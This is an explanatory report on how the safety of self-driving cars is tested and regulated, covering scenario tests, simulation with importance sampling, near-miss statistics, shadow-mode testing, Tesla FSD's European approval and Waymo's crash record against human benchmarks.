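A scenario test skips the uneventful miles and puts the car in a difficult situation. Engineers start with a description, such as "a car cuts in", choose parameters, such as the gap and the difference in speed, and then set exact values for each run.

Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed a scenario test modelled on the human driving exam (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). For cut-ins, they took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset, calculated how hard the test car would have to brake in each possible case, and compared that with how hard people brake. The test leaves out trivial cases and those where a crash is unavoidable, and samples the riskiest of the rest most densely. The car drives each selected case three times and is judged to lack the skill if it collides even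 once.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports simulation tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system popular with researchers, on 14 skills. It passed six, including following another car, obeying a traffic light and letting a pedestrian cross at a crossing. It collided in 79% of cases when a pedestrian crossed elsewhere and in 71% when an oncoming car strayed into its lane. It also failed unprotected left turns, although it crashed in only 2.6% of those cases.

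The team then tested a Tesla Model 3 with FSD 12.5.5 on a track. In five cases a dummy car turned left across its path, and in five a child-sized dummy crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The Tesla drove at 20 miles per hour and passed all ten. The researchers wanted to show that such a test is feasible, not to certify the car. Ten passes only rule out a failure rate above about 26% in cases like these. The same generation of FSD needed a safety takeover every 405 miles on Roy's first coast-to-coast trip, so a car can pass a short test and still be far from ready to drive alone.

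A passed test is evidence about untested cases only if the car behaves similarly in similar cases. Liu and colleagues assume that it does, and their confidence figure depends on this assumption, but their own work includes a counterexample. In a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck only when another car was in one particular position relative to it, so a test with the other car slightly further away could have missed the fault. Autoware's developers have since fixed it.

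Turning scenario results into a crash rate also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs:

crashes per mile = sum over all scenarios of (occurrences per mile × chance of a crash in that scenario)

If another car cuts in every 10 miles and the test car crashes in one of every 100,000 cut-ins, cut-ins cause one crash per million miles. If a pedestrian also steps into the road every 1,000 miles and the car hits one in 1,000 of them, that adds another crash per million miles, for a total of one per 500,000 miles. In a city where pedestrians step out every 200 miles, the same car would crash about once per 167,000 miles. This estimate leaves out any scenario missing from the list, however dangerous it is. The Michigan team's 14 skills cover crash types that make up 63.3% of the reported crashes in the local county.

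Betschinske and colleagues found several ways to measure how well a set of test scenarios covers real traffic, but no agreement on how much coverage is enough. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method that samples scenarios from a large database of human driving, so that the test includes both everyday situations and rare dangerous ones.

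Recordings of human drivers may not contain the hazards that an automated car creates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) combines the frequency of hazards in human driving data with the chance that a car overlooks a hazard or responds badly. The model treats hazards as external events, but a car can also create them by braking unexpectedly or staying in someone's blind spot.

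Whether scenario tests find faults better than ordinary driving does depends on where the faults are, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. If engineers divide their tests equally among 100 scenarios, each scenario gets 1% of them. A situation that makes up 0.1% of real driving then gets ten times as many tests as it would on the road, while one that makes up 20% gets only a twentieth as many. Engineers can also waste effort on faults that hardly matter. An old study of IBM software found that more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

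### Simulations with extra danger

A simulator can drive millions of miles without putting anyone at risk, but if its traffic is realistic, most of those miles are as uneventful as real ones. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues made the drivers around the test vehicle dangerous at a few chosen moments, then corrected the results for the added danger. In a 2023 follow-up, the team trained the simulated drivers using only safety-critical moments. Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that the approach cut the time and cost of testing by a factor of 1,000.

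The correction uses importance sampling. If *P* is the probability of an event in real traffic and *q* is its probability in the simulation, each simulated crash counts as only *P*/*q* of a crash:

crash rate = sum of (*P*/*q*) over all simulated crashes / number of runs

Suppose that at one junction in 100,000, another driver runs a red light into the test car's path. The simulator makes this happen at one junction in ten, which is 10,000 times as often, so each resulting crash is counted as 1/10,000 of a crash. Over 10,000 junctions, 1,000 drivers run the light and the test car hits 200 of them. The weighted total is 0.02 crashes, or one per 500,000 junctions. At the real rate of red-light running, the simulator would have needed 100 million junctions to produce 200 crashes.

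At each moment, the current version of the simulator looks for the one surrounding driver whose possible mistakes are both fairly likely and likely to cause a crash, and makes those mistakes more frequent. The other drivers behave normally. The simulator predicts which mistakes will cause a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the test car, so it may rarely test a weakness that the car has but no human shares.

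Liu and colleagues ran Autoware through about 3,500 simulated laps of a small test town. It crashed about once per 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The simulation also showed that Autoware would stop in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because the part that predicts other drivers' movements ignored traffic lights.

The simulated crash rate is meaningful only if simulated people crash about as often as real ones, and in similar ways. In the same simulator, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. However, the researchers give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjust the rates of such errors until the crashes match the statistics. The match therefore does not show that the simulated drivers would react realistically to an automated car.

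The team also fed Autoware the true positions of all road users instead of images, so the test measured its decisions but not its perception. Testing an end-to-end system like FSD would need simulated camera images realistic enough that it responds as it would to real ones.

Small gaps in a simulator matter much more for a good system than for a bad one. Suppose the simulator leaves out glare, which causes one crash per million miles. Autoware had about 3,000 crashes per million miles, so one more would barely change its rate. But if a better system has only two crashes per million miles, and one of them is due to glare, the simulator will make it look twice as safe as it is. Newer work tries to make the dangerous moments more realistic. For example, *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses real crashes from similar surroundings to guide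 simulated drivers.

Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the simulator by running comparable scenarios on the road. In their made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after they improve it, when it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 tests (2.9%).

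They then run 50,000 simulated tests and get a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. That range is a precise estimate of the simulator's rate, but the rate on the road could still be two percentage points higher or lower. The check is also almost useless for crashes, because a reasonably safe car would probably have none in 500 road tests, and a simulator that could never produce a crash would match that result perfectly.

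### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and a car can record how close each one was. A popular measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Engineers collect the moments when it falls below some threshold, fit a curve to the most extreme ones, and extend the curve to zero seconds, which is a crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this method to simulated junctions and scales the result up to crashes per year, without using any crash records.

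The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that is also used to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood. For a threshold of *y* seconds:

chance that a near miss is a crash = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) is the scale, and ξ (xi) is the shape, which determines how quickly extreme cases become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). Suppose a car has one near miss below 1.5 seconds per 1,000 miles, and σ is 0.3 seconds. The estimated crash rate depends heavily on ξ:

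| ξ | Near misses that are crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 1.02 million |
| 0 | 1 in 148 | 148,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 | 58,000 |

After 100,000 miles, the engineers would have about 100 near misses, and the standard error of ξ would be about 0.1. With these data, they could hardly distinguish a car much safer than the average driver from one much worse.

The method has nevertheless worked reasonably well on human driving. According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and others applied it to recordings of ordinary drivers and got collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using far fewer miles than a zero-failure test would need. The results depended strongly on which measure of danger they chose. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews newer studies that use self-driving cars' sensors to estimate crash risk on main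 roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Those studies estimate how risky the roads are and don't measure how safe the software is.

Near misses can be used to judge driving software only if its crashes are more extreme versions of those near misses. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes late, because it will often brake slightly late before it ever brakes much too late. It isn't true for a car that fails to detect an obstacle. For example, earlier close calls with other cars would have given little warning that Justin Demaree's Tesla would hit a metal ramp without braking.

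### Running software silently in customers' cars

A company can also run unfinished software in cars that people already drive, without letting it control anything. The software receives the sensor data and computes what it would do while the human drives. This is often called silent testing or shadow mode. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, developed it to validate automated cars. *Verification and validation*, Wang's summary of the research, describes trials with software that detects lane markings and with whole driving systems in cities and on motorways.

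Running the software silently in customer cars, without letting it control them, could supply enough miles to test emergency braking. If the software would have braked hard but the driver carries on and nothing happens, it has probably made a false stop. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven 30 miles a day, would cover the 12 million miles in 40 days without the software's mistakes endangering anyone.

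The method is much weaker for a system that steers. Suppose the silent software would have changed lanes and the driver stayed put. The recording shows only what happened after the driver's choice, not how the car behind would have reacted to a lane change. The driver also keeps the car in a sensible position, so the software's small errors don't build up, and software that would gradually drift out of its lane when in control might look fine.

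Disagreement with the driver is a poor measure of failure because the software may be right, for example to slow down near a school when the driver didn't. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes using drivers' decisions in shadow mode to train software, which is sensible if most drivers do well most of the time. For a safety claim, someone has to decide whether the driver or the software was right in each important disagreement. The customers' cars must also have the same sensors as the finished product and drive on similar roads.

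### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Its main claim should be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "on these streets, in dry daylight, the cars will have at most one injury crash per million miles". Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until they can test each one.

One of the smaller claims might be that the car rarely turns left into the path of an oncoming motorcycle. Track tests can show that the car detects a motorcycle in time, and simulation can estimate how often it misjudges the gap. The engineers also need recordings to show that simulated motorcycles move like real ones, and road data on how often the car makes such turns. If any of these four pieces of evidence is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in all four could be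 as low as 80%. Ensuring at least 95% overall requires nearly 99% for each.

Guidance from the University of York says that developers must validate a simulation before using it to justify less road testing. It also says that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, because simulation is good at checking how a system handles known difficulties but less suited to showing that it can cope with unknown ones. Developers can use road tests to find new situations for their other tests. For example, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022), Waymo's engineers could add rare situations they discovered to their track tests, and used simulation to check that the software could still do what it did before.

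A good safety case can also justify the high initial confidence that lets conservative Bayesian inference rely on fewer failure-free miles. Outsiders would need to see the evidence to judge whether that confidence is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues note that companies reveal few details of their test procedures.

Two methods may agree because they both miss the same hazards. Scenario lists and simulators are often built from the same kind of recordings of human driving. If the recordings never show a construction worker holding a stop sign, the car can pass every scenario and every simulated mile without facing one. ISO 21448 requires developers to keep monitoring their systems after release, partly to check whether they estimated the residual risk correctly.

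## What regulators require before public release

ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard, and legal requirements vary by country. A company can sell a driver-assistance system in the United States without prior federal review, but it needs approval before selling one in the European Union. Neither the US nor the EU sets a maximum number of critical failures per mile.

### Self-certification in the United States

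American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets a minimum for how well a Level 2 system must steer a car through a city. A company can therefore release a Level 2 system without first demonstrating it.

A federal performance standard can take years to take effect, as the one for automatic emergency braking shows. In 2024 NHTSA ruled that new cars must brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians from September 2029. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the agency now proposes to give large carmakers until September 2031 because the technology has progressed less than it expected. Once the standard applies, carmakers will certify for themselves that their cars meet it.

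NHTSA tests some driver-assistance features for its consumer ratings. CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA's New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026) lists four new tests, which cover braking for pedestrians, lane keeping and two kinds of blind-spot protection. A car that fails them can still go on sale. Passing them is little evidence of how well FSD drives, because FSD has to do far more than the tests cover.

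After release, NHTSA relies heavily on its Standing General Order, which requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the crash was serious enough and the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. For automated driving, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and many that only damaged property. Companies must report a crash even if they know of it only from an unverified complaint or a news story.

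NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an "early-warning mechanism" and does not collect mileage under it, so no one can calculate a failure rate from the reports alone. Some commenters wanted companies to report near misses too, but NHTSA refused because of the extra work. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation, as it has done several times with Tesla. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

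### Permission to run driverless cars

The federal government looks at some driverless cars before release, but mostly at their hardware. A company needs an exemption if its car lacks equipment that federal safety standards require, so a driverless car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals generally doesn't need one. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox the first exemption for commercial robotaxis. It waives parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA can also authorise more kinds of operation as Zoox's technology matures, which comes closer to judging how the car drives.

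States decide whether a company may carry passengers. One California agency issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying cars to the public, and another licenses companies to carry passengers. A company with a video of a flawless drive would still have to go through this process. Other states require much less, which is why Tesla's taxis run without drivers in Texas but not in the San Francisco Bay Area.

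A federal standard for driving ability is still years away. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to collect the data for one. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles. Two weeks later it wrote to developers that driverless cars had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that some had failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A simple test with traffic cones could have checked for that fault before release, but no federal rule required one.

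### What UN Regulation 171 tests

The EU and many other countries base their vehicle approvals on United Nations regulations. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) covers Level 2 systems. A national authority, or a technical service acting for it, reviews the maker's design documents and safety management, runs or witnesses track tests, and observes the car in traffic on public roads in at least one country. The public-road drive therefore counts as one part of the evidence.

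For the track tests, the maker declares the highest speed at which its system can avoid hitting, for example, a stationary car or a crossing pedestrian. The authority then chooses the test conditions. The system is credited with a declared ability if it behaves as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. This threshold is the closest the regulation comes to a maximum failure rate, but converting it into failures per mile would require knowing how often drivers meet such situations.

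The authority runs each basic test at least twice. If one run fails, it adds a third, and the system passes with two successes. For a system that succeeds in a fraction *p* of runs:

chance of passing = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)

A system that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 97% chance of passing a test, while one that succeeds in half its runs has a 50% chance. Passing a set of tests is harder. If the results of ten different tests were independent, the first system would pass them all about three times in four and the second about once in 1,000. The maker must also document the 90% success rate, and the authority can ask for more runs or vary the conditions.

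Repeating a test is most useful if the software behaves roughly the same way each time, and a neural network may not. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an April 2026 proposal deals with how repeatable such algorithms must be, and a May proposal adds a paragraph on test outcomes that do not repeat.

A system can make a mistake in a test and still be approved, because the regulation has three grades of requirement: things the system "shall" do, things it "shall aim to" do, and things it "shall be designed to" do. Respecting right of way is a "shall aim to" requirement. If the car fails to give way during a test, the maker can still get approval by explaining why this happened and why the system is nevertheless free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more overall risk than manual driving in comparable situations, but it gives no number for this human benchmark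 and no method for measuring it.

The regulation also addresses the rise in *m*, the share of failures that the driver misses. According to its text, drivers supervise a better system less closely, and the car must monitor their hands, their eyes or both. If a driver ignores the car's warnings, the car must stop. The text includes the caveat that this monitoring cannot directly detect whether a driver is thinking about something else.

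After approval, makers have to report more than they do in the US:

| | US Standing General Order, Level 2 | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| System must have been on within | 30 seconds before the crash | 5 seconds before the crash |
| Crashes to report | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Injury needing medical help, or deployment of airbags or similar protection |
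| First report due | Within 5 days | As soon as practical |
| Distance driven with the system | Not collected | At least once a year |
| How often the system switched itself off | Not collected | At least once a year |

A European authority can therefore routinely calculate a crash rate. The American order covers more of the crashes in which the driver took over well before impact, because its time window is longer.

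### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

Tesla's system did not completely fit Regulation 171, so the company also used Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which lets a national authority exempt new technology from existing rules if test results prove "at least an equivalent level of safety" to those rules. The authority must again decide what would prove this.

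According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the Dutch authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) of European driving with FSD to data from recent Teslas without it, and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics. The approval file covered more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026).

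EVXL's *RDW Confirms Tesla FSD (Supervised) Is in Its Final Review Stage* (2026) reports that Tesla's own list of evidence includes over 13,000 rides with customers. These rides are close to demonstration drives. Even if none of them had a critical failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of only one per 4,300 rides. The 1.1 million miles are much better evidence, at least about minor collisions, but they are less than half a percent of the distance needed to show that the system's death rate is as low as the American rate.

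Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked RDW to publish its evidence. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that research has found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond what mandatory features such as emergency braking already provide. RDW's choice of comparison sensibly addresses this, because recent Teslas without FSD also have those features. But RDW has not published the full results, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. It says that makers share commercially sensitive information with it.

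In its April announcement, RDW said the system was safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver so strictly. By June, RDW was saying it was "at least as safe", which is easier to defend and is all that Article 39 seems to require.

Tesla must now report to RDW every month instead of every year. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". RDW's explanation does not define "relevant". At the American rate, about 50 cars would have been in police-reported crashes over that distance, with many of those crashes caused by other drivers. Dutch roads are safer, but RDW has presumably still left some crashes out of its count.

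When a software update changes an approved system, Regulation 171 requires the maker to report the change, but the authority can accept it without new tests if it thinks the change does no harm. This is more flexible than the process described in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, in which a European authority tests every update before release. Accepting changes without new tests is practical for small fixes, but it would leave a lot to the authority's judgement for an update as large as version 15.

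### The vote on 15 December 2026

The Dutch approval is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands, but eleven other countries have since chosen to accept it. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), said it would assess the system's safety particularly in Finnish conditions, which is a reasonable precaution because the software was tested largely elsewhere.

A committee of EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to approve the system across the bloc. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. According to Tesla Mag's *Avec possibilité de vote* (2026), the twelve countries already using the system have 28.6% of the population, and Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%. Germany supports approval. On 4 December a French official said that France would vote in favour, according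 to The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*. If all 14 vote yes, adding either Spain or Poland would be enough. However, none of the twelve is obliged to vote yes, and the committee may postpone the vote. It has already met twice on the subject without holding one.

The public part of this dispute has hardly touched on failure rates. The committee has discussed the system's name, usage data and how far above the speed limit drivers may set it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026). Sweden wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. Germany settled for a new name and a cap of 10% over the limit, down from 50%. These changes are worthwhile, and they are much easier to negotiate than an acceptable number of crashes.

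Regulators have reason to be careful with Tesla's numbers. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Reuters found that the company had compared Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with all American crashes, including minor ones. Sweden's transport agency said it would look behind the headline figures.

If the EU refuses, the Dutch approval ends six months later, and Denmark's road authority expects the approvals based on it to end as well. The law allows cars built under a provisional approval to stay on sale in countries that accepted it, but it is unclear how that would apply to software that Tesla can switch off remotely.

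### China and South Korea

China also requires approval before release. Tesla launched a city-driving version there in February 2025, soon suspended it pending approval, and began offering the current hands-on version only in December 2026. An industry analyst told Global Times, in *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*, that China puts particular weight on data security, map approval and testing on local roads. A drive in California would therefore count for little there. According to the same article, Tesla warns that the system may fail to recognise traffic lights, among other limitations, but its notice gives no failure rate.

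China has long barred companies from selling a Level 2 system under a name that suggests it drives itself, according to Lautier's *Mais pourquoi Tesla renomme le FSD en Chine ?*. In July, the industry ministry published GB 44721-2026, a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. It is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, so some Chinese commentators expect no unsupervised Teslas in China before then, according to UDN's *特斯拉輔助駕駛登陸 首批四大車系十款車型適配* (2026).

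South Korea uses both approaches. Under its trade agreement with the US, it accepts American-built cars certified to American rules, and their owners can use FSD. Most Teslas in Korea come from Shanghai and have approvals based on European rules, which restrict lane changes that the driver did not signal. Segye Ilbo's *중국도 FSD 풀렸다… 한국은 언제?* reported in 2026 that those cars could not use FSD. Whether a Korean may use the software therefore depends on which factory built the car, not on how often the software fails.

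### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to defining how safe a driverless car should be. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers then decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and a company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The scheme does not cover driver assistance. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

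The British standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than matching the average driver, but it is hard to convert into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel. Goodall's model driver is one attempt at this conversion. An examiner could judge from a single drive whether a car seemed careful, as in a driving test, but not how often it would crash.

Draft UN rules for automated driving, approved in January 2026, replace detailed hardware requirements with a safety case, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) Set for Netherlands Approval on April 10* (2026). EVXL says the draft made the Dutch approval possible, but that seems doubtful because Tesla applied under Regulation 171 and Article 39, which both predate it.

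### Aviation's one in a billion

Civil aviation regulators set a numerical limit on failures that would probably destroy an airliner. Such a failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it. A car averaging 30 miles per hour would travel 30 billion miles in that time, about 360 times the average distance driven per death on American roads.

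That exaggerates the difference, because the limit applies to each kind of failure separately. The engineers who devised it assumed that an aircraft had about 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, which allows a total of one catastrophe per 10 million hours. A car averaging 30 miles per hour would cover 300 million miles in that time, 3.6 times the average distance driven per road death. The aircraft limit is therefore roughly as strict as the demand that a driverless car be five times as safe as human drivers, though a plane crash can kill hundreds at once.

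Since test flights cannot demonstrate such a rate, engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the number of independent backups. Software has no such parts, so authorities require a more rigorous development process for the most critical programs instead of a measured failure rate. Engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test it. Nobody can do that for the millions of numbers in a neural network that learned to drive from video, so carmakers could adopt aviation's target failure rate much more easily than its method of showing that a system meets it.

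### Approval before sale or correction afterwards

Approval before sale works best against faults that are common or visible in the design. A reviewer could have objected to Autopilot's weak driver monitoring before the first sale. The recall came 28 months after NHTSA began investigating, and by then about two million cars had the weak monitoring. Approval also protects pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part in a test.

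No authority can test a system over as many miles as customers drive, so testing can miss rare faults that customers will encounter. If Tesla's 1.7 million FSD customers each drive 30 miles a day with the system on, together they cover the 1.1 million miles in the Dutch file in about half an hour. A fault that causes a critical failure once per 10 million miles had only an 11% chance of appearing in that file, but would appear about five times a day across the fleet. The case for correcting faults after sale is strong, provided that somebody records them. It is weaker under American rules, because regulators collect neither routine mileage nor reports of near misses.

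Delaying release can also do harm if the system prevents crashes. For driver assistance that harm is probably small, since ETSC is right that there is little evidence of a benefit, so an 18-month review mostly delays a convenience. For a driverless service that already crashes much less often than human drivers, the same delay could lead to more deaths, as RAND argued.

Regulators can combine the two by approving a limited release. Article 39 lets the EU cap the number of cars covered by an exemption. In roughly the first two months after the Dutch approval, customers drove about 220,000 miles a day with FSD. At that pace, the fault that occurs once every 10 million miles would appear about every 45 days instead of five times a day. RDW would have more time to respond to each failure, but it would need months of reports to identify a pattern.

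## What crash records after release have shown

Customers' trips add miles far faster than any test programme, so after release a company can check its earlier estimates against its crash record. Waymo has the longest record of any driverless service. Tesla's customers have driven much further with FSD, but they supervise it, which makes its crash record harder to interpret.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

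Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and includes crashes that other people caused. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Crashes with | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
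|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are few enough that chance could have noticeably affected the count. The 95% upper bound on the long-run average is 7.75 crashes, or about 13% of the 58 expected, so the data support a claim of at least 87% fewer serious crashes than expected.

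The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had about 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo had 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, presumably because a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. The airbag data fit this explanation. In a rear-end crash, the airbags that deploy are usually in the striking car, and airbags in Waymo's own cars deployed 95% less often than the benchmark, a larger reduction than for all the vehicles involved.

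### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts its estimate of the human crash rate with police crash reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways because the comparison covers only surface streets. It also counts each vehicle in a crash, rather than each crash, to match how it counts its own vehicles.

The next step adjusts for location. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and one in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre, so they average 1.6. A taxi service that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 3.1, which human drivers would average with the same mix. Waymo does this with small map cells instead of two districts. The injury benchmark also differs greatly between cities, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in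 Phoenix.

Waymo then adjusts the injury benchmark to include crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. If police record only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true number is 47% higher than the police count. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those results don't depend on NHTSA's estimate.

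The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage is an annual average. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does more than its share of night driving, the comparison slightly understates Waymo's safety. But the benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is less useful for comparing Waymo with a sober person in a new car than with the traffic around it.

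### When no serious crashes is strong evidence

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists all three as 100% reductions. The evidence behind them is very unequal. Multiplying each city's mileage by its benchmark gives the number of serious crashes to expect from human drivers, and from that the chance that they would have had none:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected | Chance of none by luck |
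|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

Luck could plausibly explain the absence of serious crashes in Atlanta, but not in Los Angeles. Three months earlier, luck was an even more plausible explanation for the Atlanta record: Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes there when about 1.2 were expected, a result that average drivers would achieve 30% of the time. By the rule of three, the Los Angeles record supports a reduction in serious crashes of at least 70%, while the Atlanta record is still compatible with a car that has serious crashes 1.6 times as often as people do.

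The evidence from Atlanta is clearer for injury crashes, which are more frequent than serious ones. Human drivers would have had about 56 injury crashes there at the benchmark rate, and Waymo had about seven. If a system with so few injury crashes is unlikely to have an unusually large share of serious ones, we can already be fairly confident that Waymo has fewer serious crashes in Atlanta than human drivers would.

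### What Waymo's record leaves open

Waymo includes deaths in the serious-injury category and does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national death rate, about 2.8 people would die over 271 million miles, so even a record without deaths would fall just short of what the rule of three requires. As indirect evidence, Waymo cites its simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself.

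The comparisons exclude motorways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Only five of its 15 cities have a published comparison so far, and those five get hardly any snow. The totals also combine every software release since 2020, so the 95% describes an average of past versions rather than the one on the road today. Waymo correctly points out that splitting the totals by release would leave too few crashes for a firm conclusion.

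More taxis could also add traffic. A Waymo mile that replaces a bus ride adds some risk, and so does a mile the car drives empty to reach a passenger. But since Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the benchmark, the service reduces injury crashes if more than 18% of its miles replace miles people would otherwise have driven.

### Independent checks

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims. Claims are a useful check because, unlike Waymo's own figures, they depend partly on who was responsible. According to Waymo's summary, the first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

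The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Judging from these percentages, drivers of those newer cars had only about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so newer cars explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's researchers have published the benchmark method and earlier results in a peer-reviewed journal, with the most recent results covering 56.7 million miles. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions. IIHS, which is outside the company, also found fewer crashes, with a reduction of 68%.

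Quartz summarises the main objections: Waymo drives only on urban roads that it has mapped, severe crashes are rare, and most of the studies come from the company or its partners. Driving only on mapped urban roads limits where the result applies, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the benchmark comes from the same areas. The rarity of severe crashes is a reasonable objection for serious injuries but a weak one for the 183 injury crashes. The most important objection is that most of the studies come from Waymo or its partners. Outsiders can check the crashes fairly easily because Waymo lists the federal report number of each one, but they still have to take the mileage from Waymo.

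### Failures that hurt nobody

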